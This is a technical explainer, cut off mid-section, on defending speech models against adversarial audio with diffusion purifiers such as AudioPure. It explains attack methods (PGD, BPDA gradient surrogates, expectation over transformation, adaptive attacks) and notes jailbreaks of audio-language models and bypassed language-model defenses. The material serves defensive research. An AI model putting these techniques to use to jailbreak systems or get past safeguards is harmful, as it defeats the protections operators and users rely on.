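# Purifying adversarial speech with diffusion models, vocoders and neural codecs

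## Adversarial speech and the place of a purifier

Adversarial purification defends machine-learning models that take speech as input. An attacker can use optimization to find a small change to a recording, often too slight for a listener to notice, that makes the model give a wrong output or one the attacker chose. This change is called an adversarial perturbation. A purifier processes every recording before it reaches the model, to remove any perturbation while keeping the speech. Generative purifiers do this by rebuilding the audio with a model trained on natural sound.

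In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) altered ordinary recordings so that DeepSpeech, a neural speech recognizer, transcribed them as phrases nobody had spoken. They tried ten wrong phrases on each of 100 recordings and succeeded every time. Each example took about an hour to compute on one consumer graphics card. The same method also made DeepSpeech transcribe clips of classical music as speech, and speech as silence.

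### The perturbation and its budget

A digital recording is a list of numbers x, one for each sample of the waveform. Speech models commonly use 16,000 samples per second. The attacker adds a perturbation d, a list of the same length, to produce the attacked recording x + d. Researchers limit the size of d with a budget. An L-infinity budget caps the largest change to any one sample, so that max |d_i| ≤ ε. An L2 budget caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can change a few samples a lot or many samples a little.

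A common L-infinity budget is 0.002, on a scale where the waveform runs from −1 to 1. In 16-bit audio, where each sample is a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767, this is about 66 steps. *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) pairs it with an L2 budget of 0.253. This equals 0.002 × √16,000, the L2 size of a one-second, 16,000-sample perturbation that moves every sample by 0.002. On a one-second clip, the L2 attacker can therefore make any change the L-infinity attacker can, and can also concentrate the whole change in a few samples. On a ten-second clip, moving every sample by 0.002 would give an L2 size of 0.8, so an L2 budget is hard to interpret without the length of the recording. Some groups state budgets in 16-bit steps instead. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (Bai, Chen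 and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit of 30 for its L-infinity attacks, evidently in those units, which is about 0.0009 on the −1 to 1 scale.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the perturbation with the speech around it. It is 10 × log10(power of x / power of d), in decibels, and a higher value means a fainter perturbation. When Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, ran a strong attack at the 0.002 budget, the SNR settled near 31 dB, which means that the speech had more than 1,200 times the power of the perturbation. The ratio depends on how loud the recording is. If every sample moves by 0.002, the SNR is about 31 dB for speech with a root-mean-square level of 0.07 and only 20 dB for speech at 0.02. (Carlini and Wagner's average distortion of −31 dB is a different measure, which compares the loudest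 sample of d with the loudest sample of x. The match is a coincidence.)

None of these numbers measures what a person hears. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) reports that people could easily identify the targeted perturbations of the time. The paper's own attack shapes perturbations using auditory masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter ones close to it in time and pitch. A listening study found these perturbations effectively imperceptible, and the attack still produced its chosen full sentence every time. An attacker who hides energy under loud speech may therefore be able to exceed a budget of 0.002 unnoticed, and a purifier's good score at 0.002 doesn't show how well it would handle those larger perturbations.

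### The systems to protect

Most of the evidence on purifiers comes from three older kinds of speech system. A speech-command classifier picks one label from a short list, such as the digits zero to nine in Wu and colleagues' tests. It usually converts the waveform into a mel spectrogram, a table of sound energy by time and frequency band, with the bands spaced to roughly match human hearing. It then classifies the table with a type of neural network built for images. A speech recognizer produces text of any length. DeepSpeech, for example, cuts the audio into 50 frames a second, assigns a probability to every character in each frame, and decodes these probabilities into a phrase.

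A speaker verifier checks whether a voice belongs to the claimed speaker. One network turns both the test recording and an enrolled recording into embeddings, lists of numbers that characterize the voice. The system accepts the speaker if the similarity score between the two embeddings passes a threshold. The words don't matter, so verification is nearly the reverse of speech recognition, which has to identify the words regardless of who says them.

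An audio-language model is a language model that takes audio as input, usually alongside text. *ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic design as an audio encoder joined to a language model. The encoder, often the one from OpenAI's speech recognizer Whisper, turns a mel spectrogram into a sequence of embeddings. The system places these next to the embeddings of the text prompt, and the language model predicts the next word from the combined sequence.

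The sequence becomes much shorter on its way to the language model. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a system that receives the waveform at 16,000 samples a second. It computes a 128-band mel spectrogram from 25-millisecond windows, one every 10 milliseconds, and the encoder then shortens the sequence sixteenfold, so that each embedding covers about 160 milliseconds. One second of sound thus goes from 16,000 samples to 100 spectrogram columns to about six embeddings. LFM2-Audio, a much smaller model from *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), works the same way but produces 12.5 embeddings a second. One exception is the model in *LLM can Read Spectrogram* (2026), which has no pretrained encoder. A light projection layer passes the spectrogram to the language model, which learns to interpret it during training.

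A waveform purifier acts before any of this happens, so engineers can move one from a speaker verifier to an audio-language model without altering either model. However, it may not protect the new model as well. Attackers of audio-language models often want a jailbreak, a reply that the model's safety training should have led it to refuse. Jin and colleagues found that defenses borrowed from older audio work were largely ineffective against jailbreaks built for these models.

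### What a purifier has to do

Write f for the protected model, including its spectrogram step, and P for the purifier. The defended system is then f(P(x)). P has to meet two requirements:

- P(x + d) must be close to P(x) as far as f is concerned. The two waveforms may differ, so long as the difference doesn't change the output of f.
- P(x) must keep whatever the task needs. The defender doesn't know which recordings carry a perturbation, so every honest user's speech goes through P as well.

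Meeting both requirements is difficult, though either is trivial alone. A purifier could meet the first by always outputting silence, or the second by changing nothing. Chen and colleagues' tests of simple signal processing show the tension. They applied 22 transformations to the input of a system that identifies which of ten enrolled speakers is talking, with 99.8% accuracy on clean speech. With a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, accuracy was still 96.9% on clean speech but 0% under strong attacks at the 0.002 budget. Adding random noise raised accuracy under the same attacks to between 74.2% and 81.2%, but cut accuracy on clean speech to 89.2%. The attacker in this test didn't know about the noise, which matters a great deal.

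Purification is one of three common defenses, along with detection and adversarial training. Detection tries to flag attacked recordings so that the system can reject them, but leaves the audio unchanged. Adversarial training requires retraining each model with attacked recordings in its training data. A purifier needs neither a rejection threshold nor access to the weights of f, which makes it attractive for large models that few users could retrain.

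### How researchers score attacks and defenses

Robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that the defended system still classifies correctly. Wu and colleagues' undefended digit classifier gets 100% of clean clips right, but 1% after an attack of 20 steps or more at the 0.002 budget. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. If the attacker wants any wrong answer, this rate is 100% minus the accuracy under attack, as Chen and colleagues define it. If the attacker wants one particular answer, accuracy and success rate no longer add up to 100%, because the output can be wrong without being the answer the attacker wanted.

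The usual measure for speaker verifiers is the equal error rate (EER). A verifier can wrongly accept impostors or wrongly reject genuine speakers, and raising its threshold makes the first error rarer and the second more common. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. Random scores would give an EER of 50%, but an attack can push it higher by reversing the order of the scores, so that impostors mostly score above genuine speakers. Bai and colleagues raised the EER of one verifier from 1.25% to about 81%, with perturbations at an SNR above 30 dB. At the equal-error threshold, that verifier accepts about four in five impostors and rejects the same share of genuine speakers.

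The EER is computed at a threshold chosen after the fact, on the attacked trials, whereas a verifier in service has a fixed threshold. Bai and colleagues therefore report the attack success rate for an attack that aims at false acceptance at a fixed threshold.

Word error rate (WER) is the usual measure for speech recognizers. It is the number of words the recognizer substituted, deleted or inserted, divided by the number of words spoken, so it can exceed 100% if the output is long enough. On clean speech, WER also shows how much a purifier damages the words. Real-time factor (RTF) measures speed as processing time divided by the duration of the audio. At an RTF of 0.1, a ten-second recording takes one second to process. RTF depends on the hardware and on which steps are timed (Bai and colleagues include the verifier's processing time). It doesn't include time spent waiting for audio, and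 a purifier that needs a whole sentence cannot start until the speaker has finished.

### Attacks with and without the purifier

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker picks a loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse, and computes its gradient, which gives the direction to move each sample to raise the loss fastest. In the L-infinity version, the attacker moves every sample a small fixed amount in that direction, cuts back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. Chen and colleagues used 10 to 100 steps of 0.0004 each, a fifth of their budget. MI-FGSM, a related attack, adds momentum, so each step also follows the direction of earlier ones. To force a particular output, the attacker instead lowers the loss for that output.

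Computing gradients requires the model's architecture and weights, which the attacker has in a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit recordings and observe the results, and must either estimate how to change the recording from many queries or build the perturbation on a substitute model.

Attacks also differ in whether the attacker knows about the defense. In a non-adaptive attack, the attacker optimizes d against f alone, and the experimenter adds the purifier only at test time. In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimizes d against f(P(x + d)), the purifier and the model together. The adaptive attacker knows the purifier's design and weights, but not the random numbers it will draw on a given run.

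Adaptive attacks on purifiers are difficult in practice because the gradient through P may be zero, undefined or too computationally demanding to calculate. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to address this. The attacker runs the real purifier on the forward pass, but on the backward pass replaces its gradient with that of a similar, smoother function, called a gradient surrogate. The simplest surrogate for a purifier is the identity function, since a purifier should return roughly what it received, P(x) ≈ x. The attacker then purifies the recording, computes the gradient of f at the purified version, and applies that gradient to the original. Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors tend to matter little over many steps.

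The trick depends on the approximation being reasonably accurate. Chen and colleagues found that a surrogate that treats the output as identical to the input broke MP3 and AAC compression at a variable bit rate. It failed against the same formats at a constant bit rate, where the output lies much further from the input, and they concluded that a better surrogate was needed. An attack with no fixed budget succeeded against constant-bit-rate AAC, but it needed a larger perturbation, with an SNR of about 33 dB compared with 53 dB against the undefended system. A failed attack of this sort may therefore reflect a poor surrogate more than a strong defense. This is a greater concern for generative purifiers, whose output can differ a lot from the input sample by sample.

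Randomness poses another obstacle. If the purifier adds fresh noise on every run, a gradient from one run reflects that run's noise, and the next run may favor a different direction. Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with this by averaging. The attacker runs the purifier n times on the same recording, computes the gradient each time, and follows the mean:

gradient ≈ (1/n) × Σ ∇f(P_r(x)), summed over n independent random draws r.

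Here f is the attacker's loss on the model's output. The resulting perturbation works on average over the purifier's randomness, but each step takes n times as much computation. Attackers can combine EOT with a gradient surrogate.

A defense tested only against non-adaptive attacks may look far stronger than it is, and the field's history gives good reason to assume so until someone shows otherwise. Athalye and colleagues examined nine image defenses from one 2018 conference and found that seven owed their apparent strength to unusable gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Two years later, nearly every new defense came with some kind of adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) bypassed all thirteen of the defenses they chose from this group, mostly with simpler attacks than the original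 evaluations had used. Defenses for language models have fared similarly. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve, with success rates above 90% for most, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero.

Speech purifiers show the same gap. Bai and colleagues attacked a speaker verifier with 50 steps of MI-FGSM, once without and once with knowledge of the purifier. With a purifier that adds Gaussian noise, the EER was 3.80% without that knowledge and 41.60% with it. With one that adds noise from a trained network, the EER rose from 6.70% to 53.30%. It rose much less with AudioPure, the diffusion purifier of Wu and colleagues, from 3.85% to 10.40%. When Bai and colleagues removed the trained-noise purifier, the adaptive recordings that had given an EER of 53.30% gave only 1.20%, about the same as clean speech, so those perturbations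 worked only by exploiting the purifier.

Some results should raise suspicion even without a new attack. Athalye and colleagues list several signs that gradients are misleading the attacker:

- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.
- An attack with no budget at all fails to reach 100%, although the attacker could then replace the recording outright.

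Passing these checks doesn't prove that a defense is sound. Its accuracy under any given attack is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, since a stronger attack could lower it further.

Generative purifiers fall into two families. Noise-then-denoise purifiers add enough Gaussian noise to the recording to mask the perturbation, then remove the noise with a diffusion model, which is trained to do this step by step. Resynthesis purifiers reduce the recording to a compact description, either a spectrogram or the discrete tokens of a neural codec (a learned audio compressor), and generate a new waveform from it, losing anything the description leaves out. An adaptive attacker must deal with random draws and a long chain of network evaluations when the purifier uses diffusion. If it uses a codec, the attacker gets no useful gradient through the choice of discrete tokens.

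## Adding noise and removing it with a diffusion model

A diffusion model normally generates data by starting from pure Gaussian noise and removing a little of it at a time. A noise-then-denoise purifier starts from the incoming recording with a small amount of noise added, so it needs only the last few steps. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method for images as DiffPure. A year later, Wu and colleagues adapted it to the waveforms of spoken commands as AudioPure.

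### Forward process, training and reverse step

AudioPure follows the formulation that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, worked out for images. Start with a clean recording x_0. At each step n, the forward process shrinks the recording very slightly and adds Gaussian noise with a small variance β_n:

x_n = √(1 − β_n) × x_{n−1} + √β_n × z

Here z is fresh standard Gaussian noise, one number for each audio sample. A sum of Gaussians is again Gaussian, so a single formula jumps straight to any step:

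x_n = √ᾱ_n × x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_n) × ε

Here ᾱ_n is the product (1 − β_1)(1 − β_2)…(1 − β_n), and ε is again standard Gaussian noise. As n grows, ᾱ_n falls toward zero and noise makes up more of the signal.

A neural network ε_θ learns to estimate the noise. For each training example, the training program picks a clean recording, a step n and a noise vector ε at random, forms x_n, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error of its estimate:

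loss = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_n, n)‖²

An estimate of the noise also gives an estimate of the clean recording, since the formula for x_n converts one into the other. *A Stochastic Analysis Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2026) sets out the standard result that the best possible denoiser under squared error returns the average of all the clean signals that could lie behind the noisy one, weighted by their probability. The network learns what speech is like and moves noisy input toward it, although nothing in the loss concerns attacks.

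To go back one step, the reverse process removes part of the estimated noise and adds a smaller amount of new noise:

x_{n−1} = (1/√α_n) × (x_n − (β_n / √(1 − ᾱ_n)) × ε_θ(x_n, n)) + σ_n × z, with α_n = 1 − β_n

The new noise makes the result a random plausible recording at noise level n − 1 instead of a blurred average. Ho and colleagues add no noise in the final step.

### From DiffPure to AudioPure

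DiffPure adds noise to an attacked image by running a chosen fraction t* of the forward diffusion process, then removes it by running the reverse process from that point. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Nie and colleagues set t* to 0.1 and reported 89.02% accuracy on clean images and 70.64% under an adaptive attack. The best adversarially trained classifier of the same design trained without extra data had 65.24% accuracy under attack.

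For audio, Wu and colleagues took a pretrained diffusion model off the shelf. Kong, Ping and colleagues (2020), in *DiffWave*, had built a network that estimates noise directly in the waveform, and had trained one version on 31,158 one-second clips of spoken digits from 2,032 speakers. They had also noticed that this model could clean up speech with kinds of noise absent from its training, such as a running tap, if they fed the recording into the reverse process at step 25 of 200. AudioPure enters much later in the reverse process, usually at step 3:

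1. Take the incoming recording, attacked or not, and jump to step n* with the forward formula.
2. Run the reverse step n* times, with DiffWave estimating the noise each time.
3. Convert the resulting waveform to a mel spectrogram and give it to the classifier.

The digit model's schedule has 200 steps, with β_n rising evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02, so β_n is n × 0.0001. After three steps, ᾱ_3 = 0.9999 × 0.9998 × 0.9997, or about 0.9994. The speech keeps 99.97% of its amplitude, and the noise has a standard deviation of √0.0006, or about 0.0245, which is twelve times the size of a perturbation that moves every sample by 0.002. Speech with a root-mean-square level of 0.07 is only 9 dB above this noise, and speech at 0.02 is quieter than the noise.

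Somebody who knew the perturbation d could still find it in the noisy recording with near certainty, even though the noise is larger than d when the two are compared sample by sample. The recording is a point in a space with 16,000 dimensions, and the noise spreads evenly over all of them, with a standard deviation of 0.0245 in any one direction. The perturbation lies along a single direction, with a length of 0.253, ten times the noise's standard deviation in that direction. Adding noise may disturb the effect of d on the classifier, but any removal of d has to come from the denoiser.

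### Two changes for audio

DiffPure models noising and denoising as continuous processes, using stochastic differential equations. When Wu and colleagues applied this approach to DiffWave, the output still contained a lot of noise and the classifier made more mistakes. They traced the problem to two details that matter little for images.

Ho and colleagues tried two values for the variance of the noise that the reverse step adds back: β_n and a smaller value, β̃_n = β_n × (1 − ᾱ_{n−1}) / (1 − ᾱ_n). Both gave similar images. DiffWave uses β̃_n, and its output became noisy when Wu and colleagues switched to β_n. A purifier would be sensitive to this choice because it runs on the last few reverse steps, where the two values differ by the largest factor. At step 100 they differ by less than 2%, but β_n is twice β̃_n at step 3 and three times β̃_n at step 2. Where speech has no energy, an ideal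 denoiser that starts at step 3 and adds back noise with variance β_n reaches the last step with 2.5 times the noise variance that the schedule sets for that step. With β̃_n, the variance matches the schedule. AudioPure therefore uses β̃_n.

Wu and colleagues also went back to the schedule's discrete β values, which gave cleaner output and more accurate gradients for testing attacks. DiffPure replaces these values with a straight line in continuous time and computes ᾱ from an integral. For a 1,000-step schedule with DiffWave's endpoints, the integral at step 100 is within 1% of the sum it replaces. But for DiffWave's 200 steps, with the usual scaling, the continuous version gives a noise variance of about 0.00075 at step 3, where the network was trained with 0.0006.

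### What the denoiser removes

A toy model with Gaussian data shows what happens to a perturbation. Pick a direction, meaning any fixed pattern across the 16,000 samples, such as a tone at one frequency. Suppose that clean speech varies along it with mean zero and standard deviation s, and that the purifier adds noise of standard deviation σ. The best denoiser then multiplies whatever it finds in that direction by

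k = s² / (s² + σ²)

*An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (Wang and Pehlevan, 2025) derives this for any Gaussian data, with σ² acting as a threshold between signal and noise. At n* = 3, σ is 0.0245, so k is 0.94 in a direction where speech is strong (s = 0.1) and 0.007 in one where speech is nearly absent (s = 0.002).

The denoiser cannot separate speech from perturbation within a direction, so it multiplies both by k. If an attacker puts the whole L2 budget of 0.253 in the weak direction, only 0.0017 remains after denoising. In the strong direction, 0.24 remains. The denoiser therefore removes much less of a perturbation that resembles speech than of one that doesn't.

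Taking the reverse process one step at a time gives the same result. In the weak direction, the three steps multiply the perturbation by about 0.50, 0.34 and 0.038 in turn, and the product is again 0.007. The final step reduces the perturbation the most, which is consistent with a remark by Kong and colleagues that DiffWave's most effective denoising steps come at the very end.

Purification also distorts the speech. A quiet sound with s = 0.01 lies well below the noise, and the denoiser keeps only 14% of it. The random part of the reverse process then replaces what was lost with new detail of about the right strength, which may not match what the speaker produced. Even in the strong direction, the purified value typically differs from the original by about 0.034, far more than the 0.002 by which the attacker changed each sample.

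Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found the same behavior in real image models. Purification increased the average L2 distance between attacked images and their clean originals from 1.08 to 3.64, and made them less similar by a standard measure. Most of that movement came from the purifier's random draws. When Yuezhang and Wei held the draws fixed and purified many slightly different versions of one image, the radius of the cluster they formed shrank from 1.00 to 0.24. Purification mainly shrank changes that led away from natural images, while changes that led from one natural image toward another largely survived, as they do in the toy model.

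A purifier has to turn the clean and attacked versions of a recording into nearly the same audio, and that audio has to sound like the right word. It doesn't have to restore the original recording.

It is less certain how well the toy model describes DiffWave. Wang and Pehlevan cite evidence that trained diffusion models behave much like this Gaussian denoiser across most noise levels, but AudioPure uses only the lowest three of 200. Real speech also isn't Gaussian, and a trained network can use the rest of the recording to estimate which patterns are plausible at a given moment, so it should remove some perturbations that the toy model would let through. Either way, an attacker who knows the purifier can still look for a perturbation that the network treats as speech.

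### What the convergence theorem proves

Nie and colleagues support DiffPure with a theorem, and Wu and colleagues repeat it for AudioPure. Let p_t be the distribution of clean recordings after noising up to time t, and q_t the distribution of attacked ones. The theorem concerns the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, a measure of how different two distributions are that equals zero only when they match. It never increases as noise accumulates:

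d/dt KL(p_t ‖ q_t) = −½ × β(t) × F(p_t, q_t) ≤ 0

F is the Fisher divergence, the average squared difference between the gradients of log p_t and log q_t. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if p_t and q_t are already the same. *LoRID* (2024) proves the same result for discrete steps, without the differential equation.

The result is correct but gives little guidance on how much noise is enough. For a single clip whose clean and attacked versions differ by d, the divergence after n steps is ᾱ_n × ‖d‖² / (2 × (1 − ᾱ_n)). At the full L2 budget, it is 320 after one step, 53 after three and 5.8 after ten. The divergence falls, as the theorem requires, but its value after three steps corresponds to the ten standard deviations of separation worked out above. Over a whole population of recordings, the divergence can be much smaller, because one speaker's attacked clip may resemble another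 speaker's clean one.

The theorem also doesn't cover labels. If an attack turned every "three" into a natural "seven" and every "seven" into a natural "three", and both words were equally common, the clean and attacked distributions could be identical from the start, with a divergence of zero. The classifier would still get every one of these clips wrong. Small perturbations usually can't do this, but the example shows that matching distributions doesn't guarantee that each purified recording contains the word its speaker said.

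A second theorem of Nie and colleagues does deal with the recovered sample. If the network's estimate of the gradient of log p_t stays below a fixed bound, then with high probability the distance between the purified output and the clean original is at most

‖d‖ + √(e^{2γ} − 1) × C_δ + γ × C_s

where γ grows with t*, C_s comes from the bound on the network, and C_δ depends on the number of samples and the chosen probability. This limit is never below ‖d‖, the distance before purification, and it rises with every added step. It explains why too much noise does harm, but it can't show that purification does any good. For a one-second clip at n* = 3 and 95% probability, the middle term alone is about 4.4, or seventeen times the perturbation and half the L2 size of speech at a level of 0.07.

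Yuezhang and Wei tested the idea behind the convergence theorem on images. Purification brought the population of attacked images closer to the population of clean ones, but across purifiers and noise levels, a closer match didn't consistently go with higher robust accuracy.

Randomness may instead explain part of the robustness. DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86% when Nie and colleagues replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic one, and they suggested that randomness makes the purifier harder to attack. Weaker removal of the perturbation could also contribute to the drop. In the Gaussian model, the deterministic process multiplies each direction by √k instead of k, so about 8% of a perturbation in the weak direction survives rather than 0.7%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) argues that these purifiers resist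 attack mainly through randomness and cannot remove perturbations effectively.

### Results on spoken digits

Wu and colleagues tested AudioPure on the ten spoken digits, the same data used to train DiffWave. Their attacker knew the purifier and computed gradients through all of it. For comparison, they trained a classifier on recordings attacked with ten-step PGD at an L-infinity budget of 0.002. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the white-box attacks use budgets of 0.002 and 0.253.

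| Defense | Clean | L-infinity, 10 steps | L-infinity, 100 steps | L2, 100 steps | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 21 |
| Adversarial training | 100 | 86 | 71 | 65 | 92 |
| AudioPure, n* = 3 | 97 | 89 | 84 | 84 | 86 |

AudioPure is three points less accurate than the adversarially trained classifier on clean speech, but 13 points more accurate under the long L-infinity attack. Its advantage grows to 19 points under the L2 attack, a type that classifier was not trained on. Five kinds of smoothing and filtering all left accuracy at 1% or less under the 100-step attacks.

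Adversarial training did better against the black-box attack, which relies on repeated queries. Giving the attacker full knowledge of the system lowered the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy by a further 21 points, but AudioPure's by only two. AudioPure's gradients may have been of little use to the attacker, in which case a better attack could do more damage.

There is some reason for caution here, because Wu and colleagues computed gradients by the same method Nie and colleagues used for DiffPure. Yuezhang and Wei report that two other groups re-estimated DiffPure's result with stronger attacks and got 46.84% and 45.83%, down from 70.64%.

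*Diffusion-based Defences for Adversarial Audio*, an undated student project page, reports a rerun of AudioPure on spoken digits. Accuracy on clean speech was 95.2%, close to the original. Under 100-step attacks, it was 63% for L-infinity and 29.2% for L2. This is a weak source, and the setup wasn't identical, since the undefended classifier got 98% of clean clips right instead of 100%. Still, the L2 result is 55 points below the 84% originally reported for AudioPure. That gap is too large to put down to chance, and it puts the original figure in some doubt.

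The choice of classifier mattered less in the original tests. Under a 70-step attack, accuracy with AudioPure was between 79% and 85% for four spectrogram classifiers and 70% for M5, a small network that takes the waveform directly as input.

Comparisons with other generative and learned cleaners favor diffusion. Wu and colleagues trained Conv-TasNet, a network designed to separate voices, to turn attacked recordings back into clean ones. Accuracy stayed at 98% on clean speech but fell to 1% under a 70-step adaptive attack. Further training against adaptive attacks raised that to 41% but lowered accuracy on clean speech by eight points. A purifier that searched for the nearest output of WaveGAN, an older audio generator, ruined the speech and left 8% accuracy on clean clips. DiffWave had not been trained on attacked recordings, and fine-tuning it on perturbed ones brought no improvement.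 These tests don't separate the effect of AudioPure's noising from that of its denoising, but Bai and colleagues later did so on a speaker verifier.

### How much noise to add

The purification step n* controls the trade-off between removing the perturbation and preserving the speech. Wu and colleagues varied both n* and the attacker's L-infinity budget under a ten-step adaptive attack. The second row below gives the standard deviation of the added noise, computed from the noise schedule, and the remaining rows give robust accuracy in percent.

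| Budget | n* = 0 | n* = 1 | n* = 2 | n* = 3 | n* = 5 | n* = 7 | n* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (noise added) | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0173 | 0.0245 | 0.0387 | 0.0529 | 0.0741 |
| 0.002 | 3 | 94 | 90 | 89 | 84 | 77 | 67 |
| 0.004 | 0 | 76 | 89 | 86 | 83 | 74 | 66 |
| 0.008 | 0 | 27 | 70 | 85 | 84 | 74 | 68 |
| 0.016 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 53 | 69 | 57 | 63 |

On the left side of the table, accuracy follows the ratio of noise to budget quite closely. Accuracy is between 21% and 27% when the noise is about 1 to 1.25 times the budget, 53% at 1.5 times, and between 69% and 76% at a little over twice the budget. At three times the budget or more, accuracy is at least 85% if n* is at most 3.

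A separate test with n* fixed at 5 fits this pattern. Accuracy was 82% at a budget of 0.01, 67% at 0.02, 42% at 0.03, 14% at 0.04 and zero at 0.05. The noise at that setting has a standard deviation of 0.0387, so the defense failed at about the point where the perturbation became larger than the noise. A plausible reason is that DiffWave learned to remove noise of a known strength from speech, and its training did not teach it to remove a larger perturbation. However, a perturbation at a budget of 0.05 can be nearly as strong as the speech, and it is plainly visible in a plot of the waveform.

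On the right side of the table, with n* = 10, accuracy is between 63% and 68% at every budget, even though the largest budget is eight times the smallest. The attack is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of errors there. The noise at this setting is as strong as ordinary speech, and the reverse process has to generate much of its output from scratch, so digits presumably get lost even without an attack.

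The best number of steps depends on the attacker's budget. At a budget of 0.002, one step gives 94% accuracy, five points more than AudioPure's default of three. At 0.008, one step gives only 27%, while three give 85%. A defender doesn't know the budget in advance, so the default is a reasonable compromise. Each step also requires another pass through DiffWave. At n* = 3, purifying and classifying a one-second clip took about a second on a consumer graphics card.

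### Diffusion on the spectrogram

Most speech classifiers convert the waveform to a mel spectrogram, so a purifier could act on the spectrogram instead. This would be close to DiffPure, since a spectrogram can be treated as a small image. Wu and colleagues trained an image diffusion model, DiffSpec, on mel spectrograms of the spoken digits. Accuracy with DiffSpec was 99% on clean speech and 92% under a ten-step L-infinity attack, compared with 97% and 89% for the waveform version.

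DiffSpec outperformed waveform diffusion only under the ten-step L-infinity attack. When that attack ran for 100 steps, waveform diffusion kept 84% accuracy and DiffSpec 71%. Under the L2 attack, waveform diffusion led by 89% to 74% after ten steps and by 84% to 49% after 100.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the spectrogram gives the diffusion model less information than the waveform does. Another possible explanation comes from the Gaussian model. Noise added to the waveform has the same strength in every direction the attacker can use, whereas noise added to the spectrogram comes after a conversion that can magnify some changes to the waveform. An L2 attacker can concentrate the whole budget on those changes. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the two purifiers also differ in their networks and training.

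### Keywords

The only other speech in the original tests came from the Qualcomm Keyword Speech Dataset, which has four keywords in clips of 0.48 to 1.92 seconds. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned DiffWave on these recordings and set n* to 2. The purifier lowered accuracy on clean clips from 100% to 91% and raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 61%.

The 61% for keywords is a weaker result than it looks beside the 84% for digits, because the keyword attack ran for only ten steps. The matching figure for digits, with the same budget and n* = 2, is 90%. With 100 test clips, the 61% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, much too small to explain the difference. The difference could come from the keyword test's different classifier, its clips of varying length, or its DiffWave, which was adapted from at most 3,770 recordings, compared with over 31,000 for the digit model. A likely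 cause is how well the diffusion model had learned the speech in question, since the method depends on this and digits were the most favorable case possible.

These 2023 results all concern short commands. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) also describes AudioPure as a defense for single words. A classifier that chooses among ten digits can tolerate much invented detail, as long as the word stays recognizable. A speech recognizer has to get every word of a sentence right, and a speaker verifier depends on the fine detail of a voice, some of which is quieter than the noise AudioPure adds.

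## Diffusion purifiers for full sentences and for speaker identity

The simplest way to extend AudioPure to full sentences is to put it, unchanged, in front of a speech recognizer. Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, using 900 English sentences from Mozilla Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings. They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack against DeepSpeech alone, with one target phrase for each of three sentence lengths ("open all doors" for the shortest), and then varied n* from one to five.

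The table gives results in percent for short sentences (one to two seconds) and long ones (six to seven seconds). Character accuracy is 100% minus the character error rate (CER), which is like WER but counts characters instead of words. The last column shows how often DeepSpeech produced exactly the attacker's phrase.

| n* | Clean, short | Attacked, short | Clean, long | Attacked, long | Attack success, long |
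|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.0 | 19.4 | 86.1 | 24.7 | 94.3 |
| 1 | 72.1 | 42.6 | 74.0 | 35.6 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 65.3 | 45.8 | 64.8 | 40.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 58.9 | 47.5 | 57.9 | 43.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 54.9 | 47.6 | 52.2 | 44.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 50.2 | 46.4 | 47.5 | 44.4 | 0 |

Two steps stopped every attack, but this standard is easy to meet because an attack counts as failed if the transcript gets even one letter of the attacker's phrase wrong. Users also want their own words transcribed correctly, and on attacked long sentences character accuracy never passed 45%. It was already 25% without a purifier, since any two English phrases share some letters.

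Purification also badly degraded clean speech. Two diffusion steps cut character accuracy on long sentences from 86% to 65%, whereas three steps had lowered AudioPure's accuracy on spoken digits by only three points. At five steps, accuracy was almost equally poor for clean and attacked sentences, at 47.5% and 44.4%. The purifier had nearly met the requirement to treat the two versions alike, but it had also removed much of the speech.

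The denoiser is a likely cause. Kühne and colleagues used a ready-made DiffWave whose settings match those of AudioPure's spoken-digit model, so it probably had to restore words it had not been trained on. Later purifiers for sentences and voices use denoisers trained on broader speech. They also differ in the representation they purify, the additional inputs they give the denoiser, and how they choose the amount of noise.

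### Purifying a spectrogram band by band

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WavePurifier*, built a purifier for spoken commands of about five seconds. It works on the spectrogram, using an image diffusion model from OpenAI that they fine-tuned on clean speech:

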